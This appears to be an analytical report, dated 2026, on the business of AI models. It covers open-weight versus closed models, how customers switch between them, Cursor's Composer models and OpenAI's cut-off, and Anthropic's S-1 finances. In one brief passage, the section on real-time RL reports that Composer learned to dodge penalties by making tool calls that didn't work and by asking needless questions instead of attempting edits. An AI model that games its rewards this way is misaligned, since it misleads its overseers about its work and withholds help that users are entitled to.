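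The models' makers may still have had control over the other 56%. Vercel's count includes open-weight companies that serve their own models through the gateway. When a builder rents DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek, DeepSeek can see and refuse requests, much as OpenAI can, although a builder that disliked the terms could move the same model to another host. On Databricks, by contrast, the host runs the open models in the comparison, and their makers need never see a request. Two datasets can therefore show the same rise in open-weight use even though different companies are able to stop a harmful request.

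### Four months behind

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability. The best open-weight model has trailed the best closed one by an average of eight points on that index, or about four months of progress. On 1 September 2026 the gap was five points. Mozilla estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

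METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Over the 4.4 months by which open models lag, it grows by a factor of 1.74, so when the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open one could manage a task of about seven hours.

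Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The forecast is fragile because Mozilla describes its method as a simplified reproduction, and because the gap widens again whenever a closed-model maker releases something new. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway two days after Epoch's five-point reading.

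The gap also varies greatly between kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can carry out tasks by typing commands, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was much larger on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A lawyer searching thousands of documents before a merger would notice that gap more than a programmer would. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of the tests in its comparison.

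*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that AI models now have a half-life of six weeks. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, only about 13% is left after four months, so most customers have already moved to something newer by the time an open-weight model matches a closed one. A closed-model maker can keep selling a product that has no free equivalent if it releases improvements often enough, but it has to keep paying to develop new models because each one loses its advantage quickly.

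### How easily customers switch

On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three in five changed at least a quarter. In July, models that hadn't been on the gateway six months earlier processed 81% of tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that customers with large workloads use more than 30 models on average. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told TechCrunch that companies had largely stopped building everything around one lab (cxm.world, 2026).

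Older products switch models more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) samples companies that use its monitoring software. Their most common model in March 2026 was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier and already removed from ChatGPT. Tunguz expects large companies to concentrate their contracts on one or two suppliers, and argues that companies tend to keep using the first model that can do a valuable job.

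These observations are consistent if new work goes to new models while existing work stays on the models it already uses. When Kimi K3 arrived, use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, and Vercel concluded that the demand for K3 was new. The gateway grew by more than half in July, and in a market growing that fast, new models can take most of the traffic without any existing customer leaving. A half-life of six weeks therefore doesn't mean that half of all builders replace their model every six weeks.

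Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later when a US export-control order took effect, and restored it on 1 July. Daily use then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Vercel takes this as a sign that customers are free to leave. It may mostly reflect how short the first release was, since a team that had tried Fable 5 for three days had little to abandon. The episode also shows that a closed model can still be controlled after release. The order cut off every customer on the gateway, but a similar order could not recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

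Switching models also takes more than a code change. A harness written around one model's behavior may work badly with another, and a law firm or bank may have to repeat its tests and approvals. Vaughan-Nichols quotes Rauch himself as saying that harnesses and other developer tools still need adapting before they can work with any model. Rauch expects open-weight use to keep rising once they do.

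### Commodities, or only the routine work?

A commodity is a product that customers buy on price because one seller's version is as good as another's. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who invests in software companies, argues that AI models may have just become one. He expects profit to go to whoever controls the interface and brings together the most use, rather than to the lab with a slight benchmark lead. He points out that OpenAI has agreed to resell open-weight models with Baseten, a company that runs models for others. A company whose own models had no good substitutes would have little reason to do that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap between top models was shrinking and competition was moving towards cost and reliability.

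Vercel disagrees. On its gateway in July, Anthropic received 65% of spending but processed 30% of tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. In coding agents, the gateway's largest use, Anthropic received more than 80% of spending. Vercel concludes that customers first choose a level of ability and compare prices only within it, so price competition is confined to the part of the market with the least money.

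The 4.4 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic doesn't sell any very cheap models. Its cheapest, Haiku 4.5, costs about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth and DeepSeek V4 Flash a sixteenth. When customers of other companies move to very cheap models, Anthropic's relative price rises even if its own prices stay the same.

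Ramp's spending data are stronger evidence for Vercel's conclusion, because Ramp has less reason to promote one type of model and sees what businesses pay. Kharazian found that the most advanced closed models took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before, even as the average price fell. Businesses that could have saved money by switching kept most of their budget on Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra. But that spending is highly concentrated. The top 1% of businesses on Ramp account for about 80% of what the companies it tracks pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and many are venture-backed technology and finance firms. If a few hundred of these similar companies switched models at the same time, the overall spending share would change.

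Fable 5's sales suggest that customers pay for the best model only while they need it. A month after launch, it accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its sales, according to Tunguz. When Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token, nine in ten of the teams on Vercel's gateway that used Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic kept the customers who moved to Opus 5 but earned less per token from them. This is close to what Christensen predicted for products that become better than their users need, except that the first cheaper substitute came from the same company.

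The amount of work that counts as routine is also growing. Open-weight models accounted for under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, 8.6% in July and 14% in August. More than 90% of July's increase came from Moonshot and Z.ai, and little of it from DeepSeek's very cheap tokens. Moonshot's and Z.ai's newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and do long agent tasks that previously went to closed models. For now the evidence supports Vercel's reading over Tunguz's, since most of the money still goes to models without a close substitute. But capabilities that sell for a high price today will probably be available from several sellers within months, so closed-model makers will keep their premium only if customers keep finding harder work for their models.

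AI model makers may not find enough demand for their more expensive models. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Most of the recent growth came from customer support, which rose from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects support work to use cheaper and faster models. A bank can already choose among many adequate support chatbots, and if one model maker insists on keeping records or refuses certain requests, the bank's supplier can send the same questions to another. Even a model that costs almost nothing to use can do serious harm if it gives a customer a wrong answer about a debt.

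## Can application builders and model makers take over each other's business?

An application builder that can change models with one line of code still needs suppliers willing to sell to it, and those suppliers may want its customers for themselves. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has had both problems. In little more than a year it went from reselling other companies' models at a loss to training its own, and then a model maker bought it.

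### From reseller to model maker

Cursor's subscribers paid Cursor, which paid model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for tokens. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. But Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reported in 2025 that Cursor had a negative gross margin and relied heavily on Anthropic, its fiercest competitor.

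The technology news site The Information put Cursor's margin at −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning that Cursor spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 it collected. The margin falls to about −31% when free users' AI costs are included, according to *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (Zhu [祝], 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet LatePost.

Cursor tried to cover the cost of Anthropic's tokens by raising its prices, but the increases were sending customers to Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consultancy that had paid Cursor about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million at renewal and settled for $250,000. The consultancy expected its Anthropic bill to grow from almost nothing in 2025 to at least $10 million. The drug company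 Sanofi faced a fivefold price increase from Cursor, and its chief digital officer said he got a better deal from Claude Code.

Cheaper models helped more. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, which it had made from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's launch post didn't mention Kimi, and a co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

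The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large body of code to improve its knowledge. It then trained the model on realistic programming jobs inside a copy of Cursor's own harness, using repeated, scored attempts, a method Harvey later used for Tenet. Smaller rewards and penalties shaped the model's behaviour, such as a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

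| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Cursor ran all of these tests in its own harness, except for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and much less on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs. Moonshot reports that the original Kimi scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual in a different set-up. Compared with that score, Composer 2 would show almost no gain. Some of Composer 2's advantage is therefore familiarity with Cursor's harness, which is still valuable to Cursor because its customers all use that harness.

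By April 2026 Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive, which Sacra attributes to Cursor's own model, Composer, and to routing requests to cheaper models. The next version, Composer 2.5, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.1. Cursor built it from an open-weight model. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the company's additional training accounted for 85% of the computing that went into Composer 2.5. The model is available only in Cursor, so an application builder has become the maker of a closed model.

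Cursor still didn't think this was enough, and in June its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced a model with over 1.5 trillion parameters that the company was training from scratch. The training used more than 100,000 processors, over 600 times as many as Harvey used for Tenet. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), reports Truell's view that scale was now the only lasting advantage. He also said that training from scratch would give Cursor fuller control over how the model behaves.

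The computers came from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's model maker xAI in February. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. SpaceX bought Cursor with its own shares, completing the purchase on 14 August. The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue in May. This suggests that a model maker without a popular coding product will pay a lot for one, but it isn't evidence that Cursor could have financed a leading model from its own sales.

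### OpenAI's cut-off

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

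Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Anthropic responded within hours by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had Composer and Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. OpenAI's cut-off would have affected only the models that Cursor resold. Reece (2026) points out in *More on Cursor* that developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid by the token.

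The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies haven't published the terms, so outsiders can't tell which side gave up more.

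OpenAI had also said in August that it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. If OpenAI kept to that, Cursor's subscribers went without GPT-6 Astra for about three months after the model reached Vercel's gateway. Models on that gateway lose about three quarters of their traffic in three months, so withholding new models may hurt a builder almost as much as removing the old ones.

The dispute shows that a supplier can threaten even a very large customer, and that the customer is safer if it has several other models to offer. It doesn't show how many developers would have left Cursor without OpenAI's models, because OpenAI never removed them. It is also a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary builder, because few builders have an owner that has its own data centres or has spent years in conflict with the supplier. A small company on standard terms may get less than eleven weeks'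 notice.

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the code editor Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access to Claude in July after another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

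In both cases the supplier acted because a rival was buying the builder. Neither supplier cut off a builder simply for selling a competing product, and Anthropic kept supplying Cursor while Claude Code took some of Cursor's customers. Two cases in one industry don't establish a rule, but they suggest that competition from suppliers is a greater risk to builders than losing access to models.

### Model makers' own applications

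Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It could search a codebase, change files and run tests, and Zhu reports that it gradually became more popular with developers than Cursor, which had helped prove the demand for such tools. Anthropic also entered the design market. It deepened its partnership with Figma, whose software many designers use, but later launched a competing product called Claude Design. An Anthropic executive resigned from Figma's board.

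OpenAI has moved into office work with Codex and ChatGPT Work, which handle documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Its ChatGPT Sites product builds and publishes applications. Zhu cites a Brookings Institution analysis which argues that selling API access alone can't pay for training once models become similar. As described earlier, a model maker also gives up little by competing with its customers if token prices are already low.

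Model makers can also price their own applications in ways that builders can't easily match. Reece notes that OpenAI's $20 subscription covers its own coding tool, Codex, and a few outside programs such as Apple's Xcode. The subscription didn't work in Cursor, where developers who connected their own accounts had to pay for every token. A heavy user could pay much less for the same model in Codex.

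Zhu argues that model makers also have an information advantage, because they know what their next model will be able to do and can tell from API traffic which uses are growing. A promise not to keep prompts only partly limits this advantage, since the model maker still has to count tokens to bill customers. But Zhu infers copying mostly from the order in which products appeared, and a coding agent is an obvious enough idea that a model maker could have thought of it without watching its customers' usage.

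Releasing a feature first may not protect an application builder for long. Kuse, a small company whose product organises a user's files for AI, adopted a folder-based design in November 2025 and added a connection to the messaging service Slack in January 2026. Its founder, Wu Xiankun, says that OpenAI or Anthropic released a similar feature a few months after each, and that this left Kuse too little time to build user habits or revenue.

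Chinese data on office agents suggest that a company's size matters more than when it launches. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which all train models, launched office agents in 2026. In one dataset of 17 agents, three products from large companies accounted for two thirds of the growth in traffic between March and June. Tencent's product, Workbuddy, gives each free user credits worth about 25 yuan a month. For a million daily users, that would be 25 million yuan (roughly $3.5 million) a month. An investor who had looked at dozens of office-agent projects early in the year found that fewer than ten were still active.

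Model makers' applications have weaknesses too. Anthropic tunes Claude Code for its own models, which is little use to a customer that wants to send easy work to a cheaper model. A harness can also be easier to copy than a model, even when a model maker builds it. Some companies have replaced both Cursor and Claude Code with free, open-source harnesses and cut their coding bills by as much as 97%, according to Constantin. Another Chinese startup made an open-source alternative to Anthropic's design product. Within a week, nearly 50,000 people had bookmarked it on a code-sharing site, and it earned more than the startup's previous product.

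### Keeping the strongest model back

A model maker can also decide who gets its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, most of them through a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations were meant to use it to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was good enough at finding such flaws to be dangerous in the wrong hands.

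The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Security companies outside the programme had to compete using a weaker model, much as other language-learning apps did when OpenAI gave Duolingo early access to GPT-4. There is no sign, however, that Anthropic chose the partners to favour their products.

A model maker that kept its best model for its own applications would be a more serious threat. Switching suppliers wouldn't help a builder until another company caught up. If open-weight models stayed about four months behind, as they have on average, the builder could download a similar model after that time.

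### When a specialised model pays for itself

Cursor's Composer only has to write software, while a general model also has to write poems and discuss medieval history. Federico Cassano of Cursor, in a conversation published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that a model's weights can hold only so much, so using all of them for one job makes the model better at it and cheaper to run. Composer 2 fits the claim about running costs well. It uses only about 3% of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, and Cursor believes it is smaller than closed models of similar ability.

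Specialising a model no longer requires a data centre. The model has to attempt an enormous number of practice tasks. Fireworks, a computing firm that also worked on Harvey's Tenet, ran those attempts for Cursor on computers in the United States and Europe. Cursor updated the weights after each step and sent only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes. A builder that fine-tunes an open-weight model this way can keep the result and move it to another host. When a closed-model maker offers fine-tuning, the altered model normally stays on the maker's computers, so the builder loses it if the supply ends.

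Fine-tuning is a fixed cost, and the number of tasks a builder needs to recover it is the cost of training divided by the saving per task. Harvey used about 150 processors for two months, or roughly 216,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour, that would cost about $860,000. If each task then cost $1 less than on a rented model, Harvey would break even after about 860,000 tasks.

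If a better general model made Tenet obsolete after four months, Harvey would have to run about 7,200 tasks a day over that time to justify training it. That is between two and three a day for each of its 3,000 customers, which seems achievable. A builder with 30 customers would need 240 a day from each. The real threshold is higher because these figures leave out salaries and the cost of preparing practice tasks. A few large builders can probably justify training a model, while most small ones will keep renting.

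Large builders also learn more from their users. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains it on which suggestions developers accept and reject. A model maker that rents out a model can't easily see these choices, because developers make them in the builder's product. But it gets the same kind of information from its own applications, so Claude Code gives Anthropic data as well as revenue.

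Cursor uses a similar method for Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company puts a version of the model into the product, converts users' reactions into rewards and trains the model again. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, this can produce a new version every five hours. With Composer 1.5, the model's code stayed in place 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they may accumulate if a company can repeat the process several times a day.

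The method also taught Composer to avoid penalties by making tool calls that didn't work, or by asking unnecessary questions instead of attempting risky edits. A builder that trains on its users' reactions has to look for such behavior itself, as model makers do.

Coding suits specialisation unusually well, because a computer can check whether a program works by running it. By contrast, Harvey had to write a marking scheme for each of its legal tasks. Law firms' documents are also confidential, so a legal builder can't assume it may train on what its customers upload. In fields like law, a builder may have many users but little usable training data.

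### How soon a general model catches up

In March 2026, Cursor's Composer 2 was less than three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. Within three months, Cursor had released Composer 2.5 and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. On a harder version of the test, Composer 2 scored 52.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% at a high-effort setting, though the harder tasks probably explain part of the wider gap. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, so Cursor had to train its model again to get about as close to OpenAI's as it had been in March.

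Composer 2.5's cost advantage was more durable than its quality advantage. Cursor quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents and found it 10 to 60 times cheaper than the versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked above it. A new general model can overtake a specialised one on quality the day it comes out, but it removes the cost advantage only if it is also cheap.

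Medicine provides an older example of a general model overtaking a specialised one. In spring 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. That November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that the general model GPT-4 had scored 90.2% without fine-tuning. They showed the model similar questions with worked answers and combined several of its attempts at each question. The gain came from software that an application builder could have written around the model.

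In contrast, fine-tuning an open-weight model inside a new harness added 14 points to Harvey's score on its merger-review test. That test was a long task involving a folder of documents, while the medical exam consisted of short questions whose answers were mostly in GPT-4's training data. Specialised training seems to help more when the work depends on a procedure or harness that a general model hasn't been trained to use. A later general model could still erase Harvey's gain, but the company could reuse its practice tasks and marking schemes to train a better base model, so these may be worth more to it than Tenet's weights.

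A builder with nothing to reuse can lose its whole business. Zhu describes a Chinese tool for writing academic papers. In 2023, each paper cost the tool's maker 0.1 to 0.2 yuan to produce and sold for about 70 yuan. The maker took in around 10 million yuan that year, about half of it profit. Growth stopped in 2024. By 2025, Kimi and DeepSeek could write long texts for less or for nothing, and the tool's revenue fell from tens of thousands of yuan a day to a few hundred, then to zero. Its maker now offers tutoring and help getting papers into journals.

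## Who earns the profit so far, and what do forecasters expect?

Most application builders are private companies that publish only the figures they choose. The leading model makers did the same until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and an amendment filed a week later give the fullest account so far of a leading model maker's finances. According to these filings, Anthropic sells tokens for several times what they cost to produce and spends all of the difference.

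### Anthropic's first nine months of 2026

Anthropic's revenue from January to September was $33.2 billion, more than seven times its 2025 total, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The table's figures are in billions of dollars, except in the third row. Some first-quarter figures are half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
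| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Operating profit is what remains after all running costs, including research and salaries. Anthropic earned its first operating profit in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computers rented at short notice, which cost much more than those it reserves years ahead, and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

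The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. About $94 billion of that came from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. That part of the loss took no cash out of the company, so the net loss has almost no bearing on whether selling AI is profitable. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

Price competition has had a small effect on Anthropic's revenue so far. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more.

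Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a run of unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and the data-retention rule on Fable. If he is right, the data-retention rule, a safety measure, cost Anthropic some sales, although nobody has separated its effect from that of the competing models.

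### A gross margin of 85%, or 45%

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion on sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. That is a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a much larger total for computing in the same six months. At least $6.5 billion of it must fall outside the cost of revenue, and most of that probably paid for training and research. If all computing counted as a direct cost, the gross margin would be 45%. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, had used computing figures to estimate a gross margin of 44% for the second quarter.

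The 85% margin shows that Anthropic can charge far more than a token costs to produce, so one more customer is very profitable. It also counts against Korinek and Vipra's view in late 2024 that competition had pushed prices close to cost. The 45% margin is a better guide to whether the business can last, because a model maker that stopped training would soon have nothing customers wanted to pay extra for.

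Accounting choices also affect how Anthropic compares with other companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud and the cloud keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while a company that reports net would record $80 of revenue. If the $20 counts as a selling expense and the tokens cost $15 to produce, the gross margin is 85% with gross reporting and 81% with net reporting. Gross reporting also shows 25% more revenue for the same profit.

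### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic has about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and they supplied 74% of its revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion, and 21% in the third quarter, though none passed 10% over the nine months. Customers of that size have more bargaining power than small builders.

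The accounts don't show how much of this money comes from application builders. Sacra reports that 79% of revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. The 79% probably includes sales of Anthropic's own products as well as the API, because Anthropic's enterprise plan charges for usage at API rates on top of a fee per seat. A bank whose programmers use Claude Code, for example, would pay these usage charges. Growth in Claude Code could therefore hide a fall in sales to builders.

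Some builders have already moved spending away from Anthropic. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. But as a group, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Removing them all would have more than doubled the $1.3 billion operating loss, even after accounting for the savings from not serving them. Anthropic can refuse these customers, but it has a large financial incentive to delay. The estimate combines dangerous misuse with lesser breaches of contract, so the cost of refusing only the dangerous customers may be much lower.

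### Promises to computing suppliers

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, and about half falls due before 2031. At the end of September, its customers had contracted to pay only $13.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet recorded as revenue, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Of the commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from September. If all of that became computing expense in the same year, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep its third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing expense. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion in October. The actual figure needed is probably lower than $120 billion, because companies spread equipment costs over several years in their accounts.

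*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals listed in the original filing. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company will pay for its commitments easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. One quarter of slower growth isn't enough to tell which is happening.

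### OpenAI and the cost of free users

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances still comes from leaks and briefings. CNBC reported in February that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more cash than it received. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion.

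Projections leaked to the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's training costs at $121 billion in 2028, according to Galileo Research (2026), a little-known research site. That is about four times the most Anthropic expected to spend on training in any year. OpenAI didn't expect its operations to generate enough cash to cover its spending and investment until after 2030. Excluding training costs, both companies were already close to an operating profit.

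OpenAI also gives away much more of its product. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, and most people who use a free chatbot never pay for it. Suppose a company collects $100 from subscribers and spends $30 on their requests and $25 on free users. Its gross margin is 70% if it treats the free service as marketing and 45% if it treats it as a direct cost. Either choice is defensible, since some free users later subscribe and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to others. But gross margins aren't comparable between companies that make different choices.

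### What application builders keep

Before Cursor had its own models, its margin was −23%, partly because of its free users. Few builders have margins this low, but the fastest-growing ones often keep little of their revenue. Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in AI start-ups, studied 20 of them for *The State of AI 2025*. The ten that grew explosively had an average gross margin of about 25%, while the ten that grew more steadily averaged about 60%. Established software companies usually have gross margins of 70–80%.

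ICONIQ, an investment firm that has led funding rounds for Anthropic, surveyed a wider group of software companies. The companies reported an average gross margin of 41% on their AI products in 2024 and expected 52% in 2026. That increase would be good for builders, but it was only the companies' own forecast. Both samples also leave out most of the companies that failed, such as the Chinese essay-writing tool whose income fell to zero.

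Gross margins at different layers aren't directly comparable. A model maker leaves training costs out of its gross margin, but a builder that rents a model pays some of those costs through the token price, which lowers its margin. A builder with a 60% gross margin may therefore be financially healthier than a model maker with an 85% margin.

Anthropic spent about $57 on computing and infrastructure for every $100 it took in during the first nine months of 2026. The table shows where the money goes when a customer pays a builder $100, assuming that the builder's only direct cost is tokens from a model maker with the same spending ratio.

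| Builder's gross margin | Builder keeps | Model maker keeps after computing | Suppliers of computing receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 | $17 | $23 |
| 25% | $25 | $33 | $42 |
| −23% | −$23 | $53 | $70 |

In the first case, the builder already keeps more than everyone below it. In the last, the builder's investors are paying the customer's bill. These subsidies make revenue at the lower layers look more secure than it is, because some of it will disappear if investors stop paying. The builder and the model maker must still cover salaries and other costs from what they keep. Much AI spending also never passes through an independent builder.

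### Chips and clouds

No model maker or application builder earns a profit close to Nvidia's. Nvidia reported a net profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion for the year to January 2026. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $46 billion on revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, though much of that was unrelated to AI. Anthropic's total revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion.

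Nvidia is better placed than the companies that buy its chips. According to Tully, processors and related equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so much of what a cloud company collects from a model maker covers money it has already paid to Nvidia or another supplier. The cloud company also bears the risk that the model maker won't need the capacity. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computers, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared the industry's spending with its revenue.

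Some of the cloud providers' AI revenue is also money they invested in model makers, which then spent it on the providers' computers. The providers record this revenue before any AI user has paid for it. Google owns shares in Anthropic, which has committed at least $121 billion to hosting on Google's cloud. Google can keep earning this revenue only if customers eventually pay Anthropic enough to cover the hosting.

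### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2023, Matt Bornstein, Guido Appenzeller and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*. They thought infrastructure suppliers had received most of the money so far. Application companies were growing fast, but typically had gross margins of only 50–60% and struggled to keep customers or stand out. The investors saw no lasting advantage at any layer and declined to name a winner.

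Nearly four years later, most of this description still fits. Infrastructure still earns the most, and 50–60% is still a normal margin for an application that isn't growing very fast. a16z also observed that model makers hadn't reached large commercial scale, which is no longer true. The firm has invested in both OpenAI and Cursor, so it could profit whichever layer won.

In *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024), Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter estimated annual revenue of about $75 billion for chips, $10 billion for infrastructure and $5 billion for applications. In the older cloud business the order was reversed, with applications taking the largest share, and he suggested that AI could come to resemble it. Altimeter later co-led a $65 billion investment in Anthropic.

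That reversal doesn't yet appear in company accounts. Anthropic and Cursor have grown enormously since 2024, but Nvidia's annual profit is more than three times Anthropic's annual revenue. A forecast of the reversal can't be proved wrong unless it gives a date and defines "application." If ChatGPT and Claude Code count as applications, the application layer has billions of dollars more in revenue than if the term covers only products from companies that don't train general-purpose models.

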